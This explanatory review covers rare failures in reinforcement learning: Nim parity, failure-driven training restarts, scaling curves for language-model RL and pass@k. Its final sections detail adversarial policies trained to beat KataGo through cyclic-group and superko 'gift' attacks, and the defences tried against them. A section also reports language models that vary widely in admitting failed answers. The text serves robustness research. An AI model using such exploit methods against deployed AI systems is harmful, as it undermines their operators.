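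On its own, the seven-heap result could be due to too little practice. If each round used 100 games, as the description suggests, 500 rounds with about 16 moves per game would produce about 800,000 positions. The game has 645,120 possible positions, so each would be visited little more than once, even if visits were spread evenly. With five heaps, there are only 3,840 positions, and the same calculation with 10 moves per game gives about 130 visits to each.

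Zhou and Riis therefore ran two further experiments with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the neural network with tables and changed nothing else. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network, though the two were about equally good at judging who was winning. So self-play and search could teach much of the game, and it was the network that limited the choice of moves. But practice was still incomplete, because the tables were still wrong for about a fifth of positions.

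In the second experiment, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't require parity, and the same kind of network learned this within ten rounds. This shows that the training program worked, but this strategy is so much simpler than the original one that the comparison can't show how much of the original difficulty comes from parity.

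### Representation or learning?

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to a "representational bottleneck". That could mean that the network can't play correctly with any setting of its parameters, in which case more practice with the same network could never be enough. It could also mean that such settings exist but training doesn't reach them, in which case a different training procedure might succeed.

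A neural network's weights can be set to play Nim correctly on small boards. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a network directly from the rules of a game, without training the network. The Nim network played correctly in every reachable position of a small version of the game. Zhou and Riis chose the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, because it can in theory compute parity.

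Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that certain networks can't compute parity on arbitrarily large boards unless their size grows impractically fast. The proof covers only networks with a fixed number of layers, units that are either on or off, and weights and thresholds that stay within a fixed range however large the board is. In these networks, a fixed number of inputs is always enough to switch a unit on, whereas parity depends on every input. Networks with few layers can compute parity if their thresholds can grow with the board. Riis says explicitly that this limit on representation does not determine what networks can learn in practice.

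The evidence therefore points to a problem with learning. One reason is that parity can't be estimated from part of the input. If one random digit in a string of 0s and 1s is hidden, the other digits give no information about whether the number of 1s is odd or even, whereas a partly hidden Go board usually still gives some idea of who is ahead. A network that has learned part of the Nim rule may perform no better than before, so gradual improvement has little to build on.

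Self-play mislabels some positions, because a weak player may lose from a winning position, which the program then records as lost. Zhou and Riis report from earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on parity problems of moderate length. The wrong labels become rarer only as the players improve, and that improvement depends on training the network on data that contains them.

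Changing the network's input can help where more examples of the same kind do not. Riis trained networks on a million examples from games with 20 heaps, using correct answers instead of self-play. A network given only the current position rarely found the move that makes every column even, but a second network that was also given the position before the opponent's move learned to find it. The extra input lets the network avoid counting across all 20 heaps, but only if every column was even before the opponent's move, because then it only has to work out what changed and restore the balance.

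Neither study proves that self-play can't master Nim. Zhou and Riis tested one family of network designs and acknowledge that other designs and newer versions of AlphaZero might do better. Nim also differs from most control problems, where a nearly correct action usually earns nearly the full reward.

### Choosing what to practise

The humanoid's designer had to find the one place where it needed more practice. Several methods try to find such places automatically. Prioritised level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, is meant for games and simulators that generate many different levels. It scores each level by how much the agent could still learn from it, often using the error in the agent's predictions of its return, and repeats high-scoring levels more often. But it can repeat only levels that have already appeared, so it does not directly reduce the unseen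 mass.

Regret-based environment design creates or selects the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. An unsolvable level has no regret because even the best policy would fail there, so the method avoids wasting time on it. Designers usually don't know the best possible return and have to estimate it, for instance from a second agent's results.

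Training on the levels with the highest regret can still stagnate, as Beukman and colleagues explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Suppose some levels have two identical doors with a reward of 1 behind one of them. The best policy for a particular level opens the correct door, but an agent that can't tell the doors apart earns 0.5 on average, so its regret stays at 0.5. On other levels, the agent has a regret of 0.3 because it handles mazes badly, and practice could reduce this to zero. If the method always picks the highest regret, it keeps choosing the door levels and the agent never improves at mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behaviour on the door levels while searching for reducible regret elsewhere.

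In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) give the agent more practice in the situations where it loses. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which the player builds a deck and fights through three acts. In an early measurement, the final act's boss fight accounted for 7 per cent of one agent's decisions but 59 per cent of its losses. The program stores the random seed and every action leading to a situation, so it can recreate that situation exactly and restart training there.

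About half of all training episodes start from such a restart. The program distinguishes 12 situations, including the start of each act and each act's boss fight, and chooses among them largely in proportion to where complete games were lost. A loss in a fight counts 65 per cent towards that fight and 35 per cent towards the start of the act, since the player may have chosen the wrong cards earlier. Within a situation, each stored state gets the weight

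0.1 + 4q(1 − q)

where q is the estimated probability of losing from that state. A state that the agent loses half the time has a weight of 1.1, and one that it almost always wins or almost always loses has a weight close to 0.1. Hopeless states therefore take up little practice.

Chen and Xie compared this method with ordinary training and with restarts spread evenly over the 12 situations. They trained agents to play two of the game's characters, Regent and Silent, using three random initialisations for each character and method, for a total of 18 runs. Each agent learned from 50 million decisions and then played 1,024 new games at the lowest difficulty. The table shows the average share of games won.

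| Character | Ordinary starts only | Restarts spread evenly | Restarts directed by failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent | 6.97% | 6.97% | 10.55% |
| Silent | 5.57% | 5.21% | 5.60% |

Every run learned from the same number of decisions, so the gain for Regent did not come from extra training. Restarting takes additional simulator time because the program has to replay the stored actions, but the failure-directed runs replayed 10 per cent fewer actions than the evenly spread ones. Failure-directed restarts beat evenly spread ones in all three Regent comparisons, by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. For Silent the difference was small and changed sign, and three initialisations are too few to explain why the characters differ. Evenly spread restarts gave no average benefit for either character, so visiting late situations more often was not enough by itself.

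At the highest difficulty, Chen and Xie combined failure-directed restarts with much longer training, so the gains can't be credited to the restarts alone. Training on another 201 million decisions raised the win rate of a third character, Defect, from 3.0 to 7.8 per cent. After a second round of the same length, the policy won 8.6 per cent of a new set of games, while the first-round policy won 8.0 per cent of the same games. That difference could easily be due to chance.

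The number of losses in a situation is also an imperfect guide to the value of practising it. Chen and Xie give an example in which a player must pass two stages, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, so the chance of winning is 0.3. The first stage causes 40 per cent of all games to be lost and the second 30 per cent, so a method based on losses gives more practice to the first. But raising the second probability by 0.1 increases the chance of winning to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while raising the first by the same amount increases it to only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

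They also tried concentrating practice on the second of the two boss fights that end a game at the highest difficulty. They restarted episodes at that fight, repeated each fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. One character won about as often as it did with the same amount of continued training without this practice (141 games out of 1,024 against 138), and the other won less often (102 against 138).

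These losses often had causes much earlier in the game. Chen and Xie took 125 games that an agent had lost in the final boss fights and replayed the third act of each 12 times with new decisions. In 90 of the games, all 12 replays also ended in a loss, which suggests that the deck was already too weak by the end of the second act. For those games, the agent would have needed practice in choosing cards during the first two acts.

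## Very long training runs and the curves fitted to them

One of Chen and Xie's card-playing agents improved far less in its second long round of extra training than in its first, but two rounds are too few to tell whether it was close to its limit. A *scaling study* measures performance at many points during training, or for networks of many sizes. Researchers then fit a curve to the results and extend it to longer runs or larger networks. Their predictions about the remaining failures can depend on which curve they choose.

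### Two curves through the same points

A *power law* for the error has the form

error = a/nᵇ

where n is the amount of training and a and b are positive constants. Every doubling of n divides the error by the same factor, so the error approaches zero. Adding a constant f gives

error = f + a/nᵇ

which levels off at f. The level that a curve approaches as training grows without limit is its *asymptote*. A long tail of unseen situations is a reason to expect the first kind of curve, and forgetting, which can put a floor under the error, is a reason to expect the second.

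Suppose the warehouse robot's designers count failures per 10,000 deliveries after 1, 2, 4 and 8 million episodes. The table compares two curves they might fit, with n in millions of episodes.

| Training episodes | 100/n^0.3 | 20 + 80/n^0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2 million | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| 4 million | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| 8 million | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| 64 million | 28.7 | 33.9 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 24.4 |
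| 1 trillion | 1.6 | 20.2 |

If each measurement covers 10,000 deliveries, chance moves a count of 80 failures by about 9 in either direction. The first four measurements therefore can't distinguish the two curves, which differ there by at most 1.4 failures. Even at 64 million episodes, the difference of about 5 is no larger than the noise. Yet one curve predicts that failures will almost disappear, while the other predicts that about 20 deliveries in 10,000 will always fail.

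Neither curve shows which failures remain. The robot meets loose plastic wrap once in 100,000 deliveries, so wrap causes at most 0.1 failures per 10,000 deliveries. If the robot learned to handle wrap, that wouldn't visibly change either curve.

### AlphaZero learns common positions first

Board games make it possible to compare how often an agent meets a position with how well it judges that position. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did this for AlphaZero-style agents with networks of many sizes. They first ranked positions by how often they occurred in training games. The frequencies followed *Zipf's law*, which means that the position at rank n occurs in proportion to 1/n^α. The exponent α was between about 0.8 and 1. With α = 1, the position at rank 10,000 occurs a ten-thousandth as often as the most common one. (Exponents this low are possible because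 the number of positions is finite.)

Games of random moves produced a similar pattern. Each position branches into several others, so visits to each position are divided among the positions that follow it. Neumann and Gros conclude that the pattern comes mainly from the rules of the games rather than the players' preferences.

In Connect Four, a solver can compute the true result of any position. Neumann and Gros compared these results with the networks' estimates and found that the error tended to rise as positions became rarer. Larger networks made smaller errors overall. The rare positions came later in the game and took the solver far less time, so in that sense they were easier. How often the agents practised a position therefore seems to have mattered more than its difficulty. Neumann and Gros also cite an experiment on chess networks by Ruoss and colleagues, in which sampling training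 positions evenly gave better results on puzzles than sampling them by their frequency in human games.

In Oware and Checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, and some of these late positions are among the most frequent in training. The larger Oware networks evaluated late positions better than the smaller ones but opening positions worse. The improvement in late positions doesn't make up for the decline in opening ones, because a search can usually find the right move near the end without much help from the network.

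The largest Oware agent's average error fell during training. Its error on opening positions fell at first, then levelled off, and finally rose while the average was still improving. The agent was forgetting openings even though it met them often, so frequent practice doesn't always preserve a skill.

Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the training targets are the cause. The network learns to predict who will win, and the right prediction for an opening position changes as the players improve. Near the end of a game the result is already settled, so the target stays the same. As a large network fits more of these late positions, it may lose what it learned about openings and get stuck. Simply removing late turns from the training data did not solve the problem.

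### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Further training can also reduce a network's *plasticity*, its ability to learn from new experience. One sign is dormant units, which hardly respond to any input. According to Neumann and Gros, earlier research showed that shifting targets can create such units in reinforcement learning.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of changing tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a shallow network. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described a related problem, the *primacy bias*, in which an agent relies too heavily on its earliest experience and learns too little from what comes later.

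Estimates of how much training a rare case needs usually assume that each encounter teaches the agent as much as the last. On that assumption, if the warehouse robot needs ten attempts to learn to back away from plastic wrap, ten attempts after 100 million episodes should be as useful as ten at the start. But an agent that has lost plasticity might need many more, or might never learn the manoeuvre. The failure would look like a result of the hazard's rarity, even though the network's loss of plasticity caused it.

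The remedies replace part of the network. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some of its layers and let the agent relearn from stored experience. Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* keeps reinitialising a small share of the least-used units. Both remedies could make the agent worse at handling rare cases. If the stored experience no longer includes any plastic wrap, the agent can't relearn how to handle it after a reset. Continual backpropagation might also reinitialise a unit that responds only to wrap, because the unit is so rarely active that it looks unused.

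### The fitted ceiling of a language model

Some of the longest published training curves come from language models. Developers first train a *base model* on text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check them. The model is the policy, and a correct answer earns a reward.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how such training scales. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They described the average share of correct answers, R, with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

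R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the initial score and A is the asymptote. M is the computing power at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run and obtained an asymptote of 0.645, with M at about 10,900 GPU-hours and B at 1.7. On this curve, the model makes 93 per cent of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The second half of the run closely followed the prediction.

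A power law fitted to the same half of the run gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually answers every problem correctly. Leaving out the earliest data lowered this to 0.74, while the sigmoid's asymptote stayed at 0.645. With further training, the score levelled off near 0.65, close to the sigmoid's prediction. Someone who had stopped halfway and trusted the first power-law fit would have expected the failures to disappear.

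The ceiling also belongs to the training method as much as to the problems. Khatri and colleagues found that several choices moved it:

| Change | Asymptote before | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 word fragments instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

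The formula used to update the model also affected its ceiling. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards, mostly affected how fast the model approached that ceiling. Three identical runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Once the best choices were combined, undoing any single one left the ceiling within this margin, so the effects don't simply add up.

Levelling off therefore doesn't prove that the remaining problems are beyond the model. A longer run with the original arithmetic setting would have approached 0.52, but correcting that setting raised the ceiling to 0.61. The fitted ceiling also applies only to problems like those used in training. In runs with small batches, performance on other tests stopped improving early, while it was still rising on the 1,000 held-out problems.

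In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. Up to step 200, a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of computing power often fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the model trained on both levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

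For individual tests, the asymptote could be very uncertain. On one programming benchmark, Cheng and colleagues fitted two sigmoids to the same scores for the mixed model. The curve levelled off at 0.485 when they measured training in GPU-hours, but at 0.380 when they measured it in steps.

### Does longer training find new solutions?

An average score can rise because a model solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more reliably. Researchers separate these with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

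1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's average score while eliminating its rare successes. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After training, the model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 15.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

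In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models from several families with their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones.

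A large k also gives a model more chances to guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved in one mathematics collection. At least one answer had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing can't explain much of the result there, but Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) still dispute the interpretation. They argue that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so judging only final answers can make the base model look better than it is.

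In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that most training has been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, according to Khatri and colleagues, and kept training stable with several techniques, including policy resets. *ProRL* reports solution strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling.

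Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a long solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts give it about a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model succeeds in about 12 per cent of its attempts. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

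This also helps when successes are rare. Khatri and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each training problem and learned nothing from a problem if all 16 failed. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 contain a success. The model can progress faster by practising the same steps on easier problems.

Several measurements from 2026 contradict the view that the base model sets a fixed limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a noticeable share of the problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Pass@256 still tended to fall over the whole test because continued training on problems the model already solved often reduced the variety of its answers. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's.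 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also uses large numbers of attempts to find the limit of what each model can solve, and bases its training on that limit.

Cheng and colleagues found both gains and losses after training. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on a 2024 mathematics competition and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 competition. Four problems accounted for the changes on the two competitions, and for three of them the difference depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. Another test run could easily reverse such a result, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of nearly 0.3 per cent.

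They also compared the methods used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question on average (2.66, compared with the base model's 3.24), but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. The base model might have used those methods in a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only the probabilities of existing methods can raise or lower pass@k.

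Studies of the networks' internal activity haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one at the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes models' final output but not how they internally represent errors in arithmetic. The two results concern different features, so both could be right.

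Whether the model can now produce a solution matters more to the question of rare failures than whether the solution is new. Longer training can turn some persistent failures into successes, but it can also make the model stop finding solutions it used to find.

### Equal averages, different behaviour

Two training runs with almost the same average performance can differ greatly in a behaviour that the reward barely influences. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times with different random seeds, teaching models to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models had already learned to admit failed attempts, but the reward in this stage depended on solving the task and did not depend on whether they admitted failure. The final models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but the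 share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

Even rounding differences could have this effect. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. In another test, they restored one model's complete state from halfway through training and continued training ten times with different random choices. The share ranged from 11 to 88 per cent, the widest spread among eight such tests.

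A further experiment tested whether a clear training signal would make behaviour more consistent. When a polite phrase appeared in the examples without any rule for its use, the share of answers containing it ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across models. When a marker in each question showed whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

Penalising models for moving away from their starting behaviour on failed attempts also made admissions more consistent, but the small models then solved fewer problems. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models varied too, but their success rates also varied more.

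The experiment doesn't directly measure rare failure regions, because admitting failure isn't a rare situation. But as with the unmarked phrase, the average reward hardly constrains what the policy does in a rare state. Two warehouse robots with the same training and average score might react very differently to plastic wrap, and testing one might reveal little about the other.

A model can also lose a skill during a single training run while its average score rises. Cheng and colleagues' base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. Its average success rate across all 377 problems rose from 19.7 to 31.6 per cent. Losing this problem lowered the average by 0.1 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the gain.

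The average failure rate does limit how often a policy can fail in common situations. If the overall failure rate is E and a situation occurs in a share p of episodes, the policy can't fail there more often than E/p. If the robot fails in 20 of every 10,000 deliveries, it can fail in at most 20 per cent of those involving a situation that occurs once in 100 deliveries. For situations rarer than 1 in 500, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information. Only an average failure rate below 1 in 100,000 could rule out that the robot jams every time it meets the wrap.

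## Opponents that search for weaknesses in game-playing agents

An average score gives little information about situations as rare as loose wrap in a warehouse, so anyone worried about them has to look for them deliberately. In games, researchers do this by training a second program solely to beat the first. The most detailed results come from Go, where the programs under attack had trained for years and were far stronger than any human.

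### When self-play can correct an error

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Lee's only win came in game 4, which International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* ranks among the most celebrated moments in Go. AlphaGo misjudged the position in that game, the kind of error its developers called a delusion. David Silver's remedy was more reinforcement learning, so that the system could correct itself.

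Self-play training corrects an error only if the error makes the program lose games. In self-play, both sides use the same network. Suppose it wrongly rates a large group of stones as safe. The player who owns the group doesn't defend it, and the other player doesn't attack it. Neither side loses a game because of the error, so training gets no signal to correct it. Exploration and search help, since each side also examines some moves that its network rates poorly. But if exploiting the error takes a long series of such moves, self-play may find that series very rarely.

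An outside opponent doesn't have to share an agent's errors. An *adversary* is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent, the *victim*. Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020 against simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. The adversary controlled only its own body, but it could often win by provoking small changes in the victim's actions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that these humanoids performed below human level, so their weaknesses might simply have reflected limited ability.

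That explanation is much less plausible for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. When Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022, its latest network had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Even without search, the network played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

### How the adversary learns

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

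KataGo combines a neural network with a search, as the Nim programs did. The number of search visits, or positions examined before each move, affects how strongly it plays.

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but their attack did not use the network's weights. Their training procedure differed from self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played only against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
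- When its search reached a turn belonging to KataGo, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. An ordinary search would have assumed that the opponent thinks like the searcher.
- It started from a random network, which would have lost every game against a strong victim. It therefore first faced early versions of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally the latest version with up to 131,072 visits per move.

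The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was still ahead on points, then passing too, which ended the game. After only 20 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

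A new adversary attacked the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and then captured the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often that estimate fell only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

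This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and did no better with more.

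Finding the attack took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. In a separate study from the same period, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits per move, so the result doesn't depend on one program or research group.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues had expected such cycles of wins to be rare among strong players. The cyclic attack shows that a strong program can have a weakness that ordinary opponents of any strength almost never exploit.

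Copies of KataGo are also unlikely to produce such games, because a player setting up the attack has to choose moves that look bad to anyone who believes the ring is safe. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) attributes the result to the bot's systematic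 misjudgement of large cyclic groups.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those numbers are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing. Human players have since used cyclic attacks successfully against both programs, and against two others, FineArt and Sai.

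Wang and colleagues' tests on earlier versions of KataGo give some direct evidence about longer training. The adversary that beat the latest network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The remaining three quarters, more than 11,000 GPU-days of self-play, made KataGo much stronger but left it open to the same attack. But an adversary trained against an even earlier version did poorly against both later ones. Self-play therefore seems to have removed some weaknesses but not the cyclic one.

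### Three defences

Training on a known problem had worked for KataGo before. In 2019, its developer wanted to know whether it could master a famous problem that modern Go programs all failed, taken from an 18th-century collection. KataGo trained specifically on this problem for a week on 28 graphics processors, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. KataGo's page on specially trained networks, *Extra Networks*, reports that the resulting version found several important new moves.

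The cyclic weakness is harder to remove because it can appear in many different positions. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each of which addresses a different possible cause:

- KataGo's developer began some self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, so that the program would practise them.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the improved victim.
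- They also trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the network's design was responsible.

They then attacked each defended program again. The table gives the main results, with the original attack for comparison.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
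| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
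| Program with a different type of network | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

### Practising from attack positions

From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from cyclic positions. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. Even this small share of games was enough to stop the attack that KataGo had trained on.

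Wang and colleagues examined the network's internals to see what training on attack positions had changed. They compared its response to a cyclic position with its response to a position that differed by one stone, which broke the ring. The responses differed clearly only in a few parts of one deep layer. The training mainly changed those same parts, which suggests that it altered how the network handles cycles and left most of the rest unchanged.

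But when Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the defended network, its win rate recovered to 47 per cent against KataGo using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the December 2023 network, which had more than twice as much practice with such positions. They report that further training, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence, raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. The adversary still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

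The *gift attack* was completely new. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings and so was more likely to find another approach. The attack relies on the *superko* rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and needs to capture one stone in return, but superko forbids the recapture. This revives a group of adversary stones that had seemed lost, and KataGo's position collapses.

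The network had the information it needed, since it received an input marking the moves that superko forbids. The mistake probably arises because superko rarely affects which move is best. Similar shapes are harmless in most games, so a network can do well on average by ignoring the rule. The mistake takes only a few moves to play out, so a deeper search can find it more easily than it can find the danger to a ring. The gift attack works less well than cyclic attacks when KataGo has many visits.

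In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the adapted cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won more than half of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

The amount of practice might explain part of this. Chen's simulated humanoid stopped failing to stand up once 10 per cent of its training episodes began just before the hard spot. KataGo's developer gave cyclic positions a far smaller share of training, but the second defence used a share as large as the humanoid's.

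### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues began with the undefended KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once its win rate stopped improving, they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this nine times.

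With 256 visits per move, each victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training against. The victims also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, because the training data still included games from all of them. Forgetting, which caused the recurring catastrophes in Lipton and colleagues' experiments, therefore played little part here. Yet few victims reached a 100 per cent win rate, even though any amateur can beat their opponents' strategy.

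All nine adversaries captured a ring, but the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it varied. These differences hardly affect how difficult the attack is for people to stop, but the victims applied what they had learned to new variations less easily. The last adversary tended to use a very small group inside the ring, and won 42 per cent of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits per move. Training this adversary took 26 per cent as much computing as training the victim.

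Tseng and colleagues also tested an adversary that had played none of the earlier victims, as a real attacker might not have. They trained it directly against the final victim, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. It too learned to capture rings, with less than 5 per cent of the victim's computing. After 500 GPU-days, it won more than 60 per cent of its games against the victim using 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

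The defence worked much better when the victim searched more. The new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computation to succeed against a victim using 1,024 visits as against one using 256, mainly because each training game required more computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent of its games and stopped improving. Another newly trained adversary also failed at high visit counts. By contrast, the original attack on undefended KataGo had quickly extended to higher visit counts.

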